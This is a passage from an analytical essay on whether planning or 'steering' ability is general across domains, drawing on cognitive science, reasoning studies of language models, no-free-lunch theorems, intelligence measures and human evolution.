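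This gives the generalist only limited support, because an area can look general in a scan when it contains several groups of neurons, each specialised for a different kind of task, as *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* points out. A similar mixture on a larger scale had confused researchers, who long disagreed about whether Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, serves language alone or many kinds of thought. By scanning people individually, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) found that it contains one set of subregions devoted to language and another that works on a wide range of tasks (*Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*).

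According to *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients*, the multiple-demand network does little when people perform a task they have thoroughly learned, and becomes active when the problem is new or the usual response no longer works. An experienced driver on a familiar road hardly uses it. Much expert performance may therefore depend on specialised habits, with the general network needed mostly to learn them and to cope when they fail. That would favour reading "steering is general" as a claim about faster learning in new domains rather than direct transfer of skill between them.

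### Looking ahead and judging progress

*Steering systems*, an essay that defends Yudkowsky and Soares's side of the debate, shows that little of a planner needs to be general. It describes a machine with four parts: a set of actions, a world modeller that predicts what each action would lead to, an evaluation function that scores the predicted states, and a heuristic that picks which actions to consider. A few lines of code join the parts by picking promising actions, predicting and scoring their results, and repeating the process from each new state. Those lines would be the same for chess, logistics or medicine.

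But the essay assumes that the modelling and decision-making parts are already at least as good as a person's, and it describes the heuristic as the most important part. For example, if there are 30 possible actions at every step, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, possible six-step plans. A heuristic that keeps only the best three actions at each step leaves 3⁶, or 729. This makes the search a million times smaller, but it requires knowledge of which three actions to keep. In the 2016 version of Stockfish, people had written part of that knowledge as chess-specific rules.

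The evaluation function needs just as much knowledge. On the Tower of Hanoi, a player who used the obvious measure of progress, the number of disks on the right peg, and refused any move that lowered it would get stuck. In the shortest solution, that number rises to one at the first move and falls back to zero at the third. Chess players learn that giving up a pawn can improve their position, and negotiators learn when an angry silence is a good sign, but neither lesson helps much with the other activity.

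Keeping a record of which parts of a task are finished requires much less knowledge. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, calls this "summarization" and includes it among the habits it looks for in a model's written reasoning. The model lists the subtasks it has completed and works out what remains. This could work equally well for writing a proof and planning a wedding, but it doesn't show whether a half-finished proof is likely to succeed.

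### Errors over a hundred steps

Long plans are fragile even if each step is easy. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, a worker who corrects none of them has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of success. If she notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand is left wrong, and her chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The longest task she completes at least half the time grows from 68 steps to 692.

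The arithmetic is the same for surgery and software, so a system that learned to repair its mistakes in every domain would gain a great deal in all of them. However, a habit of doubting one's work is useful only if the worker can also tell good work from bad, because she has to leave correct steps alone. If she repairs nine mistakes out of ten but spoils one correct step in every hundred, her chance of success is about 33%, lower than if she had never checked.

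The ability to check results depends on the domain. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, defines verification as checking a computed result against "a known constraint or condition". For a sum or a computer program, the condition is often easy to state and quick to test. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked, and by then many other things will have changed.

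*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied the execution of long tasks separately from planning by giving language models both the plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out, much as Carpenter and colleagues had taught their students the strategy beforehand. The models still failed at simple tasks once these became long enough, which the researchers attribute to mistakes in execution rather than an inability to reason. A model was also more likely to make a mistake when its input contained its own earlier errors. Making the model larger did not reduce this effect, but letting it write out its thinking did, and also allowed it to complete much longer tasks in one go.

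This means the gain from repair could be smaller than the jump from 37% to 90% calculated above, because a repaired mistake might still make the next steps less reliable if the record of it stays in view. It also suggests that carrying out a plan is a separate skill, which a system can lack even when it knows everything the task requires.

### Teaching a model to check and backtrack

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that a system can learn a procedure separately from correct answers, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave identical reinforcement learning to two small language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with low scores.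 By the end of training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in what the models wrote:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that is failing;
- subgoal setting;
- backward chaining, which means reasoning from the target back to the numbers.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama even before the reinforcement learning. To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of worked Countdown examples that displayed them, which they call priming. After the same reinforcement learning, the primed Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When Llama was primed with placeholder text of the same length, it stayed at roughly 30–35%, so longer answers did not explain the improvement.

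Llama improved just as much when it was primed with examples that used the habits but reached wrong answers. It had evidently learned to check and try again. This supports premise 2, because it shows that at least some of the operations of problem-solving can be separated from knowing the answer.

The priming, the later training and the test all used the same puzzle, so the experiment does not show that the habits work in every domain. In a second experiment, the researchers gave Llama further pretraining on mathematical web pages, which they had selected for the four habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama again improved about as much as Qwen when trained on Countdown, while a version given pages with few of the habits improved only slightly. Habits from one kind of mathematics had helped the model learn another kind faster, though the two are closely related.

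Checking one's work is also unusually easy in Countdown, because a player only has to compare two numbers, and both models could presumably do basic arithmetic already. The four habits also weren't equally useful. When the priming examples contained all of them, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Gandhi and colleagues expect the best habits to depend on the task, and leave open which would matter in programming or creative writing.

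### Finding out what one doesn't know

GPS didn't have to look for missing information, because whoever set the problem had stated everything beforehand. People usually do have to look for it, and one good method is to choose the test that rules out the most possibilities. If a blockage could be in any of eight sections of pipe, a plumber who tests the flow at the middle rules out four, and repeating this on the remaining sections finds the blockage in three tests. Checking one section at a time could take seven. A programmer who knows that one of her last eight changes broke the software can find that change in the same way.

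The procedure is the same in both cases, but both are convenient for it because the sections of pipe and the changes to the program come in order, and a test at any point shows which side the fault is on. A doctor with eight possible explanations for a fever may have no test that divides them evenly, and she needs medical knowledge to think of the eight. A person or a system also has to notice that it lacks some knowledge before it can start. Gandhi and colleagues name the ability to identify one's own state of knowledge as another habit worth studying, but did not include it in their four.

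### Procedures and their inputs

Holding a goal and setting subgoals come closest to being general procedures. Holding a goal takes little knowledge beyond the instruction itself. Setting subgoals works the same way in every domain once somebody has supplied the possible actions and which differences between the current state and the goal each one reduces. In error repair, the loop of checking, dropping a failed attempt and trying again is general, but recognising the error often takes domain knowledge. Similarly, in the search for information, the procedure for choosing a test can be general, but knowing what its result would mean depends on the domain. Looking ahead and judging partial progress are mostly domain-specific, because nearly all the skill lies in predicting and scoring future states, which requires knowledge of the domain.

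A planner that had every general procedure but knew nothing about a domain would be as helpless there as GPS without its tables. The procedures alone therefore support the same-method and faster-learning readings more than direct transfer, which requires the system to already have knowledge of the new domain. GPS had that knowledge only if a programmer typed it in, whereas pretraining gives a language model some knowledge of most subjects that people write about. If training on mathematics made such a model better at checking its work and dropping bad ideas, it might immediately become better at drafting contracts too, as long as it could already tell a bad clause from a good one.

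## Can any skill be general if no method works on every problem?

A planning procedure could be useful in every domain even if it needs different knowledge in each, but one theorem seems to rule out any general skill at bringing about outcomes. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all methods of searching for a good option, including random guessing, perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that beats guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than guessing on others.

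### Three boxes

Suppose three closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and a searcher wants to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight possible arrangements. If she works from left to right, the first 1 turns up

- in the first box she opens in four arrangements (100, 101, 110 and 111);
- in the second in two (010 and 011);
- in the third in one (001);
- never in one (000).

She gets the same counts if she starts from the right or from the middle. Choosing the second box based on what's in the first doesn't help either, because the first box's contents give no information about the other two. If the first box holds a 0, the other two can hold 00, 01, 10 or 11, and each of them has a 1 in half of those cases.

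McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, gives the theorem in symbols. For any two search methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Each *f* is one possible problem, here one arrangement of the boxes, and both sums run over all of them. *m* is the number of options the searcher has tried, *d* is the list of values she has found, in order, and *P* is the probability of getting that list. If *m* is 2 and *d* is (0, 1), both sums equal 2 for every pair of methods, because the searcher finds a 0 and then a 1 in exactly two arrangements. Any score for a search depends only on the values found, so all methods have the same average score.

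The theorem assumes that a searcher never tries the same option twice and learns about the problem only from the options it tries. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of a search for the lowest point of a landscape. Over all possible landscapes, a method that heads uphill does better than one that heads downhill as often as it does worse.

### What real problems have in common

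The standard reply is that real problems are a tiny, unusual sample of all possible problems. In most possible landscapes, the height at one spot is unrelated to the height a metre away. Real hills have slopes, so walking downhill usually leads somewhere lower.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version of the theorem, which shows what such a reply needs. All methods have the same average performance only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the values of any problem in the set always gives a problem in the set. Suppose a searcher knows that exactly one of three boxes holds a 1, so the possible arrangements are 100, 010 and 001. Shuffling any of these gives one of the three, and every search order takes two openings on average to find the 1. Now suppose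 she also knows that the 1 is never in the right-hand box, which removes 001 from the set. Searching from left to right then takes 1.5 openings on average, while searching from right to left takes 2.5.

However, Wolpert points out that knowing real problems aren't all equally likely doesn't tell us which method suits them. If the 1 is never in the *left*-hand box, for example, working from right to left is better. McDermott answers that the standard search methods may already suit the problems people care about, so researchers need not redesign them for each domain. Whether they do depends on what real problems are like.

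In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give some evidence that a method can exploit the simplicity of real data in domains its designers never had in mind. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string, and real data sets are among these rare exceptions. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on airline delays for example, into images, and a type of network designed for photographs could still learn from them. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that simple rules generate, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

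A preference for simplicity is an assumption about the world, as Wolpert would say, but someone who thinks steering is general only needs it to be general in this world. However, the experiment supports only the same-method reading. A network that has learned to predict airline delays still needs data on online clicks before it can predict those. For training in one domain to help in another, the two must share something more specific than simplicity, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show whether they do.

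### Two ways to measure generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence in 2007 that avoids treating all problems equally. It scores an agent by its success across environments and gives simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing actions, and Υ(π) is its score. Each μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. An agent that is perfect in a single 3-bit environment and useless everywhere else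 scores 1/8, the same as an agent that is perfect only in eight 6-bit environments. (Any real environment would need a far longer program.)

Nobody can compute this score exactly. To be sure of *K*(μ), one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of them keep running, and no general procedure can determine whether they will eventually stop with the right output. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

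A more serious limitation for this question is that the measure depends only on how well an agent does, so an agent with many separate skills can get the same score as an agent with one widely usable skill.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes success at tasks from the ability to adapt to new ones, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the learner already knew, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from those it has met. Suppose a Spanish speaker and someone who speaks only Korean reach the same standard in Portuguese after 300 hours of lessons. They would do equally well in a Portuguese exam, but the Korean speaker would rate higher on Chollet's measure because she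 started with less knowledge that she could reuse.

This definition is close to the faster-learning reading. It requires an estimate of what the learner already knew, which is difficult for a language model pretrained on a large part of the web. A model that learns a "new" task from three examples may have been trained on thousands of similar tasks. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks, which matters because a person who learns languages quickly may be slow to learn carpentry.

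### Are people general?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that even humans, the usual example, have general intelligence. In late 2025 he called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains "are in fact extremely general".

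Hassabis reasoned that brains and large AI models are roughly Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. According to Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'*, he accepted some specialisation in practice because of the no-free-lunch theorem. LeCun maintained that people are extremely specialised and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

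The next year, LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that we feel general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and these skills proved much harder to program than chess, which people find hard. They even deny that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good at chess in any objective sense, because it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him. They answer Hassabis that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

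Neither argument settles much about steering. A cheap laptop can also run any program given enough time and memory, but that doesn't make it able to manage a hospital. Most possible problems are noise that no mind could solve, so failure at them doesn't distinguish a person's skill from a thermostat's.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more useful standard in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. They agree that people aren't universal and can't learn to play chess as well as the best machines. They use "generality" to mean the power to learn. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea's surface, but each would die in the other's habitat. People have flown faster and dived deeper than either in machines they designed, though evolution didn't select people for either ability. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion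 in 1997, couldn't play draughts. By this standard, people are far more general than Deep Blue.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads limited resources over endless tasks has almost nothing left for each. DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein shapes because its designers concentrated on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a machine that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist. They add that when tasks compete for space in one network, training on one can harm performance on another.

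The resource argument is about which system will be best at a task. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist, but she can still treat most patients. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Those are the cases where a shared planner would save effort.

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI systems that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and at other useful tasks, and they would measure progress by how quickly a system learns. They refuse to call this ability general, but it plainly is on the faster-learning reading, so part of their disagreement with the generalists is over a word. The rest of the disagreement is about how a machine would become so adaptable. Goldfeder and colleagues favour many specialised components, with engineers designing how the components work together. Training one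 component need not improve the others.

### Is there a single scale?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a mind can be more or less general, but deny that anyone can rank minds on one scale. They think of general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and there is no natural way to decide how much each should count.

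Which of two systems ranks higher overall can depend on how much each skill counts. For example, one system might score 90 for proving theorems and 30 for negotiating, while another scores 60 and 50. If the two skills count equally, the first system has the higher average, 60 to 55. If negotiating counts double, the second does, by about 53 to 50. The scores don't show which weighting is right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a high IQ test score nor a ridiculous mistake is enough to tell whether an AI system is broadly capable. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people find strange. Human abilities must look strange from the outside too, since people can learn languages but can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

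Some comparisons hold despite this argument. A system that does better than another in every domain ranks higher however the domains are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Transfer doesn't require a single scale either. For example, a student who learns to plan essays might improve a lot at history and a little at chemistry.

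The strict generalist view is harder to defend. If steering skill comes in many kinds and has no single level, it isn't clear what has to be high before the skill becomes general.

### What the world-model theorem leaves out

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs a world model to reach varied goals through many steps. Their theorem is stronger support than a definition would be, and it counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's idea that an intelligent agent can do without such a model and use the world itself instead.

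To see how the proof works, suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this can work it out from an agent's choices. She tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two goals, having the door open at most *k* times or having it open more than *k* times. A competent agent will choose "more than 10" if *k* is 10 and "at most 50" if *k* is 50. An agent that always chooses the likelier goal will switch when *k* reaches 30, so the observer can infer that the chance is about 0.3. She can repeat this for every action in every state.

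Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. The models recovered from their choices were still fairly accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer chains of subgoals. The models can be inaccurate about very rare events, because an imperfect agent need not have learned about them.

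*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves that the result also holds for agents that choose partly at random, though the observer learns less precisely. Suppose an agent's chance of success is always at least three-quarters of the best possible, on goals with up to 201 subgoals. For an event with an even chance, the observer's estimate of the probability is then off by at most about 0.06 if the agent never acts at random, and by at most about 0.09 if it may.

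But all these goals belong to one environment, whose probabilities never change. If the agent moves to a house where the lever works 80% of the time, it may keep choosing as if the lever worked 30% of the time. One could even program an agent to act perfectly in the first house and at random in every other building. It would meet all the theorem's conditions for the first house, so the theorem can't show that skill in one environment carries over to another.

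A generalist could correctly reply that the real world is a single environment containing laboratories, chessboards and courtrooms, so an agent that succeeded at enough goals throughout it would need a model of it all. But the proof derives the agent's model of each action from goals that involve that action. An agent's choices about the lever are evidence of what it knows about the lever, not of what it knows about persuading a jury. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a set of simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge for any task. Their theorem guarantees this only if the tasks cover the whole environment, which training on mathematics alone would not do.

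## Does the path from foraging to rocketry show a general planning ability?

Training on mathematics alone would not cover the whole world, but neither did the lives that shaped the human brain. For most of our history people gathered plants, hunted, made stone tools and dealt with their neighbours, and yet their descendants have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as strong evidence that skill at steering can spread far beyond the tasks that produced it. Their argument has four steps:

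1. Natural selection shaped the human brain through tasks such as foraging, toolmaking and living in groups.
2. None of our distant ancestors had more surviving children because they were good at designing rockets.
3. People design rockets anyway.
4. So whatever selection produced for the old tasks must also work on tasks that look nothing like them.

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It argues that our ancient ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, and that selection produced a stronger ability to learn. A mouse can learn its way through a maze, but people can learn stranger and more complicated things, and are better at combining what they have learned.

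Yudkowsky gave two shorter versions of the argument in his debate with Ngo. He recalled once telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and that they design cars with brain regions that evolved for other work. He also said that theorem-proving reuses people's reasoning about handaxes and each other.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, was troubled by the same gap between what people can do and what their ancestors needed. He wrote in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that selection should have given early people a brain only "a little superior to that of an ape", but that they had one nearly as good as a philosopher's.

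Wallace based this partly on living foragers. He thought they needed barely more intelligence than many animals, which was a prejudice, but he rated their brains highly. In a passage that Downes quotes in *Evolution of Mind*, Wallace judged them capable of "equal average results" to Europeans after similar development. Selection cannot prepare a species for needs it doesn't have yet, so Wallace concluded that some other power must have shaped the human mind.

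Wallace's puzzle looks less mysterious now, partly because foraging is harder than he thought. A hunter following a wounded antelope has to work out from a few marks in the sand how long ago it passed and where it is heading. She may also need to persuade others to help her carry the meat home. The gap between these demands and those of philosophy is still large, but smaller than Wallace described.

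Biologists also now accept that a trait can evolve for one use and later serve another, and they call such a trait an exaptation. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly. Exaptation removes the need for Wallace's extra power, but it leaves open whether people who took up engineering repurposed one general planner or dozens of separate abilities that each turned out to have a second use.

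### Searching for food and searching for words

Hills, Todd and Goldstone (2008), in *Search in External and Internal Spaces*, looked for traces of foraging in more abstract thought. Someone doing a word puzzle has to decide when to move on to the next set of letters, much as someone picking berries has to decide when to leave a bush that is running low. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, helps to regulate foraging in many animals and attention in people. Hills and colleagues therefore proposed that brain mechanisms for searching physical space later came to direct attention.

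In one experiment, 41 students made words from sets of letters, then foraged on a computer screen, then made words again. To forage, they steered an icon around a blank field to find hidden pixels. For 19 students the pixels lay in four large patches, and for the other 22 they lay in 624 tiny ones. Before foraging, the students spent about 86 seconds on each set of letters. Afterwards, those who had searched the large patches stayed about 17 seconds longer than before, and those who had searched the tiny ones left about 16 seconds sooner. The students seemed to expect words to be clumped or scattered as the pixels had been. Students who explored more of the screen also moved on from each set of letters sooner, whichever field they had searched.

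Anvari and Marchiori (2021), in *Priming exploration across domains*, did not find this effect in a much larger group. They used the same kind of word puzzle but a different foraging task, in which people clicked on squares of a grid to uncover points. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data, so publication did not depend on the result. Among 339 people, those who had searched clustered grids cut their time on each set of letters by 33 seconds, and those who had searched scattered grids cut theirs by 32. The result ruled out an effect larger than 0.36 standard deviations, whereas the 2008 experiment had reported one of 0.83. An experiment as small as the 2008 one would have had only a 20% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.36.

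Anvari and Marchiori also describe a closer replication by Mekern that found the opposite of the 2008 result. In Mekern's study, the foraging task had also affected people's search in the opposite way, so the result could count for or against the hypothesis. Priming of this kind is therefore doubtful.

Even if the effect is real, it would show only that the two kinds of search share a setting for when to give up. Hills and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how quickly they produced correct words, so there was no sign that the students had carried over a skill from one task to the other.

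The biological evidence is better. *Exploration versus exploitation in space, mind, and society* (Hills, Todd and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that searching memory and searching physical space share neural mechanisms, which suggests a common evolutionary origin. But similar problems can also lead to similar methods without a shared origin. Foragers often search more closely around a place where they have just found food. According to *A guide to area‐restricted search*, people listing animals from memory similarly name several related ones before moving to another group. Some computer programs also search widely at first and then concentrate on promising areas. These programs did not evolve from foragers, so the resemblance supports the explanation that similar problems lead to similar methods, but it doesn't show that skill in one domain transfers to another.

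### Self-control in 36 species

Foraging might also have favoured self-control, because an animal that can pass up a poor meal may get a better one later. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (Beran, 2015) describes two tasks that MacLean and colleagues (2014) used to test 567 animals from 36 species. In the A-not-B task, an animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched it move to another, and had to resist searching the old place. In the cylinder task, it learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder for food. The experimenters then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to keep reaching round the side instead of grabbing straight at the visible food.

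Species with larger brains did better. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but the size of their social groups made no clear difference. According to National Geographic's *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence*, brain size and variety of diet together explained about 82% of the variation in the primates' scores. We would expect this pattern if foraging had selected for a general ability to control behaviour.

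However, the two tasks may not measure the same ability. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, analysed another team's results from five similar tests on seven primate species. Scores on the A-not-B task grouped with scores on a test of waiting for a larger reward, while scores on three tests that involved getting food from behind or around obstacles formed a second group. They also found that, in MacLean's data, species with high A-not-B scores tended to live in larger groups and travel farther each day, while cylinder scores were more closely related to diet. They concluded that self-control in the stricter sense evolved to keep social groups together, and that the cylinder task mostly tests an understanding of physical causes. Their samples were small (14 species for the comparison of the two tasks), so this conclusion is tentative too.

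Birds complicate the link with brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* reports that three members of the crow family matched great apes at holding back an unhelpful movement. The link with diet also has exceptions. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, mentions pheasants that did badly on versions of the cylinder task but ate a wider range of foods.

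Resisting the urge to grab food is only a small part of planning, and a raven that can do it still can't design a bridge. Thousands of species have foraged for millions of years, but only one has built rockets, so selection for foraging cannot be enough by itself to produce a mind that can do engineering.

### Minds made of special-purpose parts

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think evolution gave people many specialised mechanisms. Their best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right, and nearly half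 chose the A and the 4.

People do far better if the same puzzle is about a social rule. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show a beer, a cola, the age 25 and the age 16. Most people see at once that they should check what the 16-year-old is drinking and how old the beer drinker is. According to *Reason and less*, the share of correct answers rises from roughly 6% to 80%. Cosmides and Tooby argue that the social version triggers a mechanism that evolved to detect cheaters, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. In the strongest form of their theory, the mind consists of thousands of such mechanisms, each of which solved a particular problem for our ancestors.

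To test whether people do well on the drinking version simply because they know about drinking ages from experience, Cosmides tried unfamiliar rules, such as one that allowed only men with tattoos to eat cassava root. People still did well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the two versions involve different tasks. In the version with letters, people judge whether a rule is true, but in the version about drinking, they take the rule for granted and look for who might be breaking it. The second task could be easier for any reasoner, with or without a cheater detector.

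Language models offer a further comparison, since nobody thinks they evolved to catch cheats. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that the content of a problem affects their reasoning in much the same way as it affects people's, and the Wason task was among the tests. Ordinary learning can therefore produce an effect of this kind without an evolved mechanism. (The comparison isn't clean, because the models learned from text by people who show the effect.)

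Even if the cheater detector exists, it doesn't explain rocketry. A mind made entirely of mechanisms for finding mates, choosing leaders and catching cheats would have none specifically for orbital mechanics. Anyone who holds this theory has to explain how people combine or repurpose those mechanisms to do engineering, and that explanation may include something fairly general. But the Wason results are evidence against the simplest generalist view, because if people had one all-purpose reasoning ability, their performance should not depend so much on whether a rule is about vowels or beer.

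### What people learn from each other

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a different explanation of how people came to dominate the other apes. He argues that our main advantage was the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture. Language let people pass on knowledge more exactly, and free hands and wide travels gave them more uses for it. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but Hanson thinks culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough of it for knowledge to build up. If so, two species with quite similar brains could have very different histories.

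He supports this with a claim about timing. He writes that whatever first set humans apart let the number of humans the world could support grow faster, but did not immediately make that number much larger. Farming and industry later had the same effect. He takes this as a sign that all three changes helped people spread innovations. He makes a similar argument about AI, which he expects to improve mostly by accumulating content.

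The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops the cultural explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The local people's diet included nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they knew how to prepare safely. The explorers ate it without preparing it properly, grew weaker and died. They were presumably as intelligent as the local people, but they lacked this knowledge and couldn't work it out in time.

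Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and physical causes, but much better on social tasks, such as copying somebody's solution. If people had mainly evolved better general problem-solving, one might expect the children to do better on both kinds of task. The result fits the idea that people evolved a special talent for learning from each other, though a difference in general ability could also appear later in childhood.

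Rocketry depends heavily on that kind of learning. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation of 1903 gives the speed a rocket gains as

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with propellant and *m*₁ is its mass without it. Reaching orbit takes a gain of about 9 km/s. If the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, *m*₀ has to be *e*³, or about 20, times *m*₁, so 95% of the rocket's mass at launch must be propellant. An engineer who knows this can see why large rockets drop their empty tanks on the way up. The equation relies on Newton's laws and logarithms, both from the seventeenth century. The Apollo programme also relied on Wernher von Braun and other engineers who had spent years building rockets in Germany. A brilliant forager without access to this knowledge and experience could not have planned a Moon landing.

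But culture cannot be the whole explanation. Accumulated knowledge is useful only to a species that can learn it, and people can learn navigation, tax law and organ-playing from books and teachers. Yudkowsky observes that chimpanzees can't work as scientists, even with human science all around them, which suggests a difference between their brains and ours. Hanson replies that most animals refuse to take our orders, even ones they could understand. That might explain why chimpanzees don't sweep floors for us, but it hardly explains why none has learned algebra. So the cultural explanation still requires humans to be very flexible learners. However, it casts doubt on the idea that a single mind that had become good at foraging already had most of what it needed for engineering.

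### How much the reuse of old abilities proves

A reader of the 2021 debate objected to the remark about handaxes. Evolution never selected anyone for proving theorems, so people who prove them must be using abilities that evolved for something else. This would be true whether those abilities formed one general planner or a patchwork. The lack of a Car Design Cortex is likewise weak evidence for a general planner, because cars haven't existed nearly long enough for evolution to produce one.

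An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose someone thinks a general planner and a patchwork are equally likely. Mathematicians would certainly reuse old abilities under either theory, so seeing them do so should leave her at even odds. The number of new fields people have mastered, and how well they have mastered them, might change her mind. If she thought our actual range of achievements had an 80% chance of arising with a general planner and a 40% chance with a patchwork, her odds should shift to two to one in favour of the general planner. These numbers are invented, and with only one such species to study, nobody has a good way of estimating the real ones.

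The argument therefore still has some force. People have succeeded in many fields that played no part in their evolution, and with only a random patchwork of old abilities they would probably have failed in more of them. But we might not notice the fields where our patchwork fails, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue about human blind spots.

Yudkowsky said in a 2023 podcast that if humans were fully general, they would be as good at coding as they are at football or throwing. The argument he makes with Soares requires only the weaker claim that what evolved for one set of tasks turned out to be useful for many others.

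### The small genome

The argument also has to carry over from people to machines. In the 2021 debate, Ngo pointed out that people inherit very little of what their parents learned, because it has to pass through the genome, so they must learn nearly all of it again. This limit is called the genomic bottleneck. Ngo said, and Yudkowsky agreed, that a looser bottleneck would have made individual people much less capable at unfamiliar tasks, because evolution could have stored more ready-made knowledge in the brain, with less need for a powerful learner.

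The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits of information, or 6 billion bits in total. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its neurons. Even if the genome did nothing except describe those connections, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 of them. The genome can therefore specify how the brain grows and learns, but not most of what an adult knows.

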